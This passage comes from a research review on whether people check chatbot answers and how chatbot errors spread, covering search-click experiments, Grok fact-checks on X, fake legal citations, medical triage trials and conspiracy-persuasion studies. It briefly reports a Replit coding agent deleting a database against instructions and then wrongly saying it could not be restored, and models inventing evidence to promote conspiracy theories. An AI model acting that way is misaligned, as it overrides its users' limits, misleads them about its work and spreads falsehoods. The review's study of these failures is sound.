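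The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. The table gives the average number of clicks per search on outside links, excluding advertisements.

| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

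Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared. People were randomly assigned to see them or not, so differences between people or searches are unlikely to explain the drop. The second row provides a further test because it covers pages the extension did not change, and on those pages the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate.

The table also allows a comparison like Pew's. Among people who saw overviews, searches with an overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63), which is very close to the experimental result. The summaries may well have caused most of the gap in Pew's data too, but nobody could have known that from Pew's data alone.

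Relative differences are more reliable here than absolute rates. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw Google as usual clicked on something in about half of searches without an overview, far more than the 15% Pew found. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link that its researchers found when they reran the search weeks later, so it probably missed many clicks.

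People follow links even less often when they use a chatbot. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, and from Google in 31.1% of searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never went from it to an outside website in that period. But many sessions had no links to follow, either because the person wanted help with something like a draft or because ChatGPT answered without searching. These figures also don't count people who checked an answer by searching in a new tab.

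In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot, and most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. This may help explain how links can raise trust even when people don't open them.

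Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, had people keep a diary while they learned about nutrition for eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google without AI summaries. People described checking a fact against another source in 3 of 98 ChatGPT entries (3%) and 27 of 140 Google entries (19%). In three more ChatGPT entries, they mentioned meaning to check but not doing it. Only 35 of the 80 participants finished, and some may have checked without writing it down. Comparing sources is also easier with Google, which lists several on one page.

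### What a missing click means

A person who doesn't click may have trusted the answer blindly, recognized it as correct, needed nothing more, cared little about the question or given up.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked on no outside link in 72% of searches when they saw an overview, and in 54% of the same kinds of searches when the extension hid it. This suggests that about three-quarters of the searches that ended without a click when an overview was shown would have done so anyway.

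In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to watch recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether people had found what they wanted. The judges rated 53.2% of searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample contained more difficult sessions than usual, so these rates don't apply to search in general, but they show that searches without a click often succeed.

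Browsing records don't show whether the answers people read were right. Someone who believes a false answer and leaves satisfied looks the same in the records as someone who reads a true one. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Agarwal and Sen's participants were equally satisfied with Google whether or not they saw overviews, but their ratings don't measure how many errors they believed.

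A click isn't always a check either, because people also open pages to read more or to buy something. People can also check health information without clicking, for instance by asking a doctor, so a survey can pick up checks that browsing records miss. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 (48%) had followed its advice, so at least 18 had followed advice without cross-checking it.

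Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People may have checked chatbots' answers less partly because they acted on them less, since they had little reason to verify advice they didn't plan to take. With only 63 chatbot users, the exact percentages are uncertain.

These low rates can be consistent with Kelley and colleagues' survey, in which three-quarters of people said they check at least sometimes, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully choose "sometimes". The Reuters Institute's results are harder to reconcile with the browsing records. Nearly half of the people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through, yet most households in Shi and colleagues' records never did. But those households may not have been using ChatGPT for news, and the records leave out phones.

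People may understate how much they check. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had opened web pages for every question.

### When a check is worth the trouble

Whether skipping a check is unreasonable depends on what an error would cost. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, a check would reveal the error with probability $d$, acting on the wrong answer would cost $L$, and the check itself costs $c$. Checking is then worthwhile on average if

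$$p \, d \, L > c$$

Google's AI Overviews got about 9% of short factual questions wrong in February 2026. If a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, it is worthwhile when a wrong answer would be worse for the user than losing 2 / (0.09 × 0.8), or about 28, minutes. An error in the dose of a blood thinner is that serious, but an error in a film's release year rarely is. If the error rate fell to 1%, the threshold would rise to 250 minutes. People can reasonably check less as chatbots become more accurate, so a fall in checking isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

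People also couldn't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. The people in the video experiment who relied on the chatbot after two accurate rounds were arguably behaving sensibly too, since a wrong answer about the Louvre did them little harm.

The argument is weaker as a defense of what people actually do, because it assumes that they roughly know $p$ and $L$. In *The Decision to Verify*, people opened web pages just as often for right answers as for wrong ones. Møller and colleagues' participants felt as sure of false answers as of true ones. People who underestimate $p$ will skip checks that were worth making, and those who overestimate it will make needless checks or reject right answers without checking them.

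Checking can also be harder on the questions where it matters most. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews lacked citations more often for high-risk health questions than for low-risk ones, which raises $c$ where $L$ is large.

The formula also includes only the user's own losses. Someone who passes on an unchecked answer saves two minutes, but if the answer is wrong, much of the harm falls on the people who believe it. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the user and still leave other people worse off.

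## Cases and platform records of wrong answers spreading

A chatbot's wrong answer usually misleads one person at most. It becomes public misinformation if that person believes it and repeats it to others. Once the claim is on a web page or in a social media post, a chatbot may find it and use it to answer someone else.

### From one wrong answer to many readers

The table follows a million answers through this chain. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any study.

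| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People ask questions | | 1,000,000 answers |
| The answer is wrong | 10% | 100,000 answers |
| The person believes it | 70% | 70,000 people |
| No check reveals the error | 80% | 56,000 people |
| The person repeats it in public | 5% | 2,800 posts |
| Others see the post | 50 per post | 140,000 viewers |
| A viewer believes it | 20% | 28,000 viewers |

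In this example, the chatbot misleads 56,000 people directly and 28,000 more through posts, or 84,000 in all. Halving the error rate would halve the total to 42,000, as would halving the share of people who believe a wrong answer or the share who miss the error. Halving the share who repeat the wrong answer would lower the total only to 70,000, because most of the people misled had asked the chatbot themselves.

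The size of the audience can change the total far more than any of these percentages. If people believed every wrong answer instead of 70% of them, the total would rise from 84,000 to 120,000. But if one of the 2,800 posts reached a million people and a fifth of them believed it, that post alone would mislead 200,000. Better accuracy therefore helps most in the typical case, but the worst outcomes depend on whether someone with a large audience repeats an error.

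The example treats the steps as independent, which is too simple. People probably repeat surprising claims more than dull ones, and Li and Aral's participants were slightly more willing to share an answer that came with links. The table also leaves out what happens when a repeated error becomes a source for later answers.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers can't see what people do with the answers. But on the social network X, users can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, or an account run by the AI search company Perplexity, and the answer appears as a public reply.

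Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language posts that asked either bot to check a claim between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a later version of the study, which has two more authors and puts the number of requests at 1,555,275. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*

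In the later version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts that people had asked about. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The 57.9% therefore measures agreement rather than accuracy, and even an excellent fact-checker would have scored only about 59%, probably because many posts mix facts with opinion or leave out context.

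An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, was less favorable to Grok. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The later version used a larger sample, but its conclusion isn't yet firm because the result changed so much between versions.

In the earlier version's comparison of the two bots, one called a claim true and the other called it false on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. If those claims were clearly true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so their error rates on the shared posts add up to at least 13.6%, an average of at least 6.8% each. The real rates are probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

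Few people see a typical Grok reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and 76.8% of users asked Grok only once in the sample. The posts they asked about had much larger audiences. Even those that never received a correction from other users averaged nearly a million views, although a few viral posts raise that average.

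So a false reply from Grok usually reaches few people. But the median doesn't reflect how far the most widely seen replies spread, and in the worked example one popular post did more harm than all the others combined. Users can also repeat a reply's contents elsewhere, which these records don't capture.

Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply, whereas Community Notes, the corrections that X users write together, took a median of 21 hours to appear. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually displayed a note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. Users get a correction hours sooner if Grok is right, but they may pass on an error before anyone publishes a better answer if it is wrong.

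People on X ask chatbots about true posts as well as false ones. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. They had Perplexity rate a sample, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two chatbots can make the same error, so this agreement is only moderate evidence that about half the posts were true.

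Wrong verdicts can therefore do harm by confirming a false post or by leading someone to reject a true one. Community Notes can't repair the second kind of harm, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Grok's verdicts are also often hard to check, because only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Breaking news and photographs

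During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six days after the story first appeared online, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots whether data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed this. Six repeated the claim as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also told users the story was true, and Perplexity's reply cited "multiple credible reports".

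A chatbot that searches the web during a breaking story finds mainly what others have already posted, and several of those reports may be copies of one rumor. Someone who reads its reply may still think that the chatbot has investigated the story and counts as a second source. Anyone who then quotes the chatbot adds another apparent confirmation. Grok draws on current discussions on X for its replies, so a false confirmation posted there could end up in a later answer. The NewsGuard test doesn't show that this happened with the cargo planes.

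Chatbots have since become better at following the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions. Many answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. This matters for rumors because people who have just read one are likely to build it into their question.

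War also produces many misleading pictures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting. After American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, manipulated content spread much further than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

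In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several chatbots about each claim it was checking, just before publishing its article. Some wrongly identified pictures and footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel. They also described AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official. The charity selected claims that were already causing confusion, so its examples don't show how well chatbots identify ordinary pictures.

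Chatbots can also make people doubt a genuine photograph. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted pictures of National Guard soldiers sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them. Grok told a user that the pictures probably came from Afghanistan in 2021. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* found 434 replies to Newsom's post that tagged Grok, nearly 68% of them about the images.

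People who ask a chatbot where a photograph came from may assume that it can trace the file. A model that uses only the picture matches what is in it, such as soldiers lying on a floor, to scenes and events in its training data. Many events look alike, so a plausible match can be wrong by thousands of miles. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of the picture, which can show that it is older than the event in question. An earlier copy is direct evidence, unlike a chatbot's match, though a new photograph may have none.

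### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best-documented example of chatbot errors reaching other people, because opposing lawyers look up the citations and judges write about what they find. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

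A language model can easily imitate a legal citation because citations have a fixed format, with the parties' names, a year, a court and a number, and the training text contains many of them. But the model may never have learned whether a particular combination belongs to a real case. An exact number can easily convince someone who thinks chatbots look up their answers.

The English High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) shows how convincing the result can be. It covers two cases in which lawyers had used AI or the judges suspected they had. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The citation number she gave is real but belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to house someone during a review of their case, when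 the statute gives the council a choice.

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at the age of 11. Her written record referred three times to an apparently invented 2024 decision, *R v J*. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Nobody seems to have noticed the error until the CPS gave the record to the boy's lawyers in October, and they discovered that *R v J* didn't exist.

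The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the boy's challenge. They did not explain where the citation came from, as Rose notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026). The evidence that AI produced it comes from the Guardian. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the newspaper understood that an internet search had returned an AI summary containing the false details. The CPS told the Guardian only that the error came from "legal research using the internet".

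If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor typed a search and read what appeared above the results, and she may not have thought she was using a chatbot. The CPS has a policy that restricts the use of AI and requires people to check its output, but this does little for an employee who doesn't recognize that a summary on a search page is AI output. This is a guess, because no public account describes what she believed.

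### When a chatbot describes itself

People sometimes ask a chatbot about its own reliability, work or mistakes, as if it were a witness, but it generates these answers the same way as any others. It can normally use the current conversation, and sometimes saved notes or records of its actions, but it can't search everything it has written for other people or reliably observe the calculations that produced an answer.

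Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text is a poor test of authorship. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. When it answered yes, he withheld their grades. The university later cleared several students, while one admitted having used ChatGPT in the course. ChatGPT had no record to check in either case, so it could only respond to the style of the essays and the suggestion in the instructor's question.

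People also mistake a chatbot's apology for an explanation. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked", and some news headlines repeated this as its reason. People who destroy something by accident often say they panicked, so the agent's reply fits the pattern of an apology and isn't evidence of the cause.

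The same agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway instead of questioning the agent further, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost his data. The agent's account of which commands it had run was easier to trust because he could compare it with the records.

Journalists can mistake a chatbot's description of its own reliability for evidence, even when the description is sensible. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News asked Grok whether it was a dependable source for fact checks. Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* printed the reply that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source". Other evidence supports that statement, but Grok's reply adds nothing to it, just as a reply that it was completely dependable would not have been evidence that it was.

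### Haste, motive and planted pages

Some errors spread for reasons other than people misunderstanding chatbots. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the person who spread an error would have acted differently if they had understood how chatbots work.

The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025) describes a mother who represented herself in a family case and cited decisions that didn't exist. She accepted that she had used AI, and the judges found that she hadn't meant to mislead them. Someone with no legal training or lawyer might well have checked the cases if she had known that AI can invent them.

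Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose errors are much harder to explain by ignorance. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Yet he filed a brief with quotations that didn't appear in the real cases he cited. After learning of this, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He presumably knew that AI makes mistakes, so haste or carelessness is a better explanation.

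The CPS gave a similar explanation for citing nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports the CPS's statement that AI may have been the source of the error but that "the operative cause" was a failure to check. This is fair as a statement of professional duty, but it doesn't explain why the lawyer failed to check. Someone who believes that a tool looks up real cases will see less need to check them.

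Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, observes that lawyers keep filing invented citations despite court orders, formal guidance and courses on using AI. Some may not have seen the warnings, while others may have known the risk and expected not to be caught. Products advertised as better than they are can also mislead a careful lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in specialist legal tools that search for sources before answering.

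Money is a more likely cause than misunderstanding when a website publishes invented quotations in bulk. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, names five supposed EFF staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. None of them exists. Richman argues that publishers use AI because it costs less than paying journalists. Learning that chatbots invent quotations might help readers, but not a publisher that doesn't care whether its quotations are real.

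Propagandists create false pages on purpose. According to NPR, networks of pro-Kremlin websites were producing articles in large numbers before generative AI became popular, and at least one has since used it to publish more. These pages can mislead people who read them, and they can also turn up when a chatbot searches the web. The chatbot may then summarize a page accurately and still give a false answer, and a user who opens the link will find that the source supports the answer.

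Planting pages is likely to work best on subjects that few others have written about. If a propagandist invents an incident in a small town and publishes it on fifty sites, a search for the incident may return nothing else. A false claim about who won a national election would appear among thousands of accurate reports. Once journalists have debunked a story, a chatbot can also find their articles. That may help explain why chatbots did fairly well in NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test, although the stories were all recent.

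Users who believe that AI search tools consult only authoritative sources are more exposed to planted pages. But planted pages would still deceive some people who understand the tools well, because the deception targets the evidence they would use to check the tools' answers.

### Counting cases without a rate

The largest collection of cases is a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started in April 2025. It contained an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

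The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Lawyers still use AI, and Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. Since the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions afterward. He has had the least time to find decisions from recent quarters. The errors may also be changing, since real cases with false quotations, like those in Brinsa's example, are harder to notice than cases that don't exist.

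Even a complete list of court decisions would not show how often lawyers and litigants file invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions, not all fake citations. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

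Calculating a rate also requires the total number of court filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows. If it were 100,000, then 2,334 cases would be about one in 43, and if it were 10 million, about one in 4,300. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". But Lee told the Guardian that the British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Both could be right, since the problem could be much larger than the recorded cases and still affect only a small share of filings.

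Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. That majority doesn't show that they are more likely than lawyers to trust an invented case, because they may file more AI-written documents or have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes.

News reports are an even less representative sample than court decisions. Newspapers cover a prosecutor who cites a nonexistent case while prosecuting a child, but not a man who repeats a wrong date at dinner. Journalists also have little reason to report that a chatbot answered correctly and its user decided not to share a rumor. Estimating how often each outcome occurs would require a random sample of chatbot answers and a record of what people did with them, including the answers they didn't pass on.

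## Trials of whether chatbot use leaves people better informed

In a randomized trial, researchers can count the people who learn something true from a chatbot as well as those it misleads. They assign some people to use a chatbot and others to an alternative, then test what each group believes. The result depends heavily on the alternative, because chatbot users can end up better informed than people given no information but worse informed than people who use a search engine.

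### Political facts in Britain

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about British politics or current affairs, or 13% of all eligible voters. This is a generous estimate of chatbot use for the election, because the question covered any political issue over four weeks. When asked where they got political information, 9% named chatbots, 54% named television and 29% named internet search.

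The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 British residents. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy), and the other two served as a comparison. Some used a search engine, and the rest used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

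| Change in agreement | Chatbot (584 people) | Web search (563 people) |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Discernment, meaning how much more a person believes true claims than false ones, therefore rose by 0.31 points with a chatbot and 0.18 points with a search engine. Both gains are small. The chatbots' apparent lead isn't reliable, because the difference was close to zero in the researchers' full analysis, which allows for changes on topics people didn't research.

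The data don't quite support "as effectively," though. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 on their model's scale would be negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. That whole range would have to lie within 0.05 of zero to show that the two methods are equivalent. Researching a topic at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that these chatbots canceled the benefit of doing research.

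Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes on average instead of 20. In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support what the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's belief in the true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

The topics probably favored the chatbots, because all four are long-running issues that many people have written about, and the true statements came from think tanks' published reports. The trial didn't test breaking news, on which the EBU's audit found many outdated answers. The comparison is also dated, because the chatbots didn't search the web, as many now do, and the search group didn't have the AI summaries that now appear above many results.

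Most other comparisons with search have found that chatbot users reach similar accuracy with less effort. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing search. Participants did equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap between feeling informed and being informed, based on an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. People who got political information from a chatbot were more confident and thought they had learned more than people who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Because the content was the same, the conversation itself seems to have made their judgment worse.

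### Medical decisions

In a KFF survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A wrong conclusion can therefore delay treatment or lead to a needless visit.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes Bean and colleagues' randomized trial with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Anyone who had tested only the models would have greatly overestimated how well their users would do.

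Some of this loss can occur because patients may leave out a decisive symptom that they don't know matters, and the model may not ask about it. Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one of their four scenarios, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later reveals that they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, which can be life-threatening. All three models first suggested home care for an upset stomach and listed warning signs. None asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

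Across the four scenarios, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, none gave such advice before asking, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The patients were scripted, so these tests show how the models behave but not what a real patient would have done next.

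*MedRoundsQA* (2026), which also used no human patients, examines 943 failed consultations with somewhat older models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that would have settled the diagnosis. In 40%, it stayed vague even after it had enough information.

People can also fail to benefit from a ready-made chatbot answer. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether the symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and decided again. With Ada's advice, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's, it was essentially unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

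Participants read a prepared reply and couldn't chat, so ChatGPT's result can't be due to a badly run conversation. Ada was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%). People who saw its advice therefore improved about two-thirds as much as they would have by always following it.

ChatGPT may have had less help to offer. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews earlier tests of deciding how urgently someone needs care, in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 70% for language models alone and from 47% to 62% for laypeople. This decision seems to be much harder for models than naming the condition, which Bean and colleagues' models did almost perfectly. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used the tools themselves. Some complained of generic replies, and some found the amount of information overwhelming.

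ChatGPT has changed a great deal since that trial in March 2024, but newer models still make mistakes with patients' questions. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports tests of six models, including the recent Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 questions. Even after the researchers told the models which mistakes to avoid, an average of 47.5% of the responses contained at least one error. Some of those responses may still have been useful, and nobody has shown how much better patients do with the newest models.

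### Fact-checks of headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment, which found that a chatbot's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, and others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by humans. The researchers asked half the participants which headlines they believed and the other half which they would share.

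ChatGPT's verdicts were lopsided.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

People who saw human fact-checks scored 18 percentage points higher on discernment than people who saw none. People who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower than people who saw none, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

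Two kinds of verdict made readers' beliefs less accurate. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When its reply was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, though this result is fragile because it rests on only two headlines. The unsure replies often said that something was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. Expressing uncertainty is generally better than guessing, but readers have to know how to interpret it.

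Participants could have learned more from ChatGPT's verdicts than they did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% if every "unsure" counts as wrong. But 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Someone who rejected every headline that ChatGPT called false and believed all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. Participants could not have known this, because nobody told them that "unsure" usually meant "true".

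Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had called them false. Looking may not have caused this, because people probably check headlines they already find plausible.

A stronger model produced better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss them with GPT-5.1, and rate them again. The researchers limited the chatbot's web searches to either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, plus fact-checking sites. It still judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly.

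In the first of the two experiments, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when the chatbot correctly called them true and fell by 0.96 when it wrongly called them false. People followed its mistakes about true headlines as readily as its correct verdicts. They were somewhat less swayed by its mistakes about false headlines. Trust in those headlines fell by 0.78 points when the chatbot correctly called them false and rose by 0.45 when it wrongly called them true. The chatbot's politics made little difference.

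These reactions help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Suppose people react this way to verdicts on 20 true headlines. A chatbot that is right about 18 and wrong about 2 would raise trust by an average of (18 × 0.93 − 2 × 0.96) / 20, or about 0.74 points. ChatGPT 3.5 was right about 3 and wrong about 4, so its verdicts would lower trust slightly, even before counting the 13 it was unsure about. Chatbot fact-checks can therefore start helping people who haven't become better judges, but the benefit then depends almost entirely on the chatbot's accuracy.

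### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Many researchers had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to investigate why the conversations work.

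Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard, with evidence and arguments | 10.9 points |
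| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. The AI didn't need to seem neutral. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by more than 10 points. This is another case of people being wary of AI in general but convinced by a particular answer, and here it benefited them.

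In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single written message tailored to the person's reasons for the belief lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the benefit doesn't require a conversation. Nearly a quarter of people who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

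Nobody in these experiments looked up their theory with a search engine or read a good article about it, so the results show that chatbots can deliver persuasive evidence, but not that people learn more from them than from other sources. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that humans might do as well if they had the same evidence. Outside the experiments, believers may also never ask a chatbot for counterarguments, whereas the researchers had told the AI to provide them.

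The same method can make people less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when told to promote the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to debunk it. Participants found the arguments for the theory stronger and more informative than those against it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, arguing for the theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before.

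Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when told to promote a theory, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. All of these models were told to take a side and allowed to invent evidence, so the results show what someone could deliberately do with a chatbot, not what happens when a person asks an ordinary question. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had talked to GPT-4o believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

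### After the chatbot is gone

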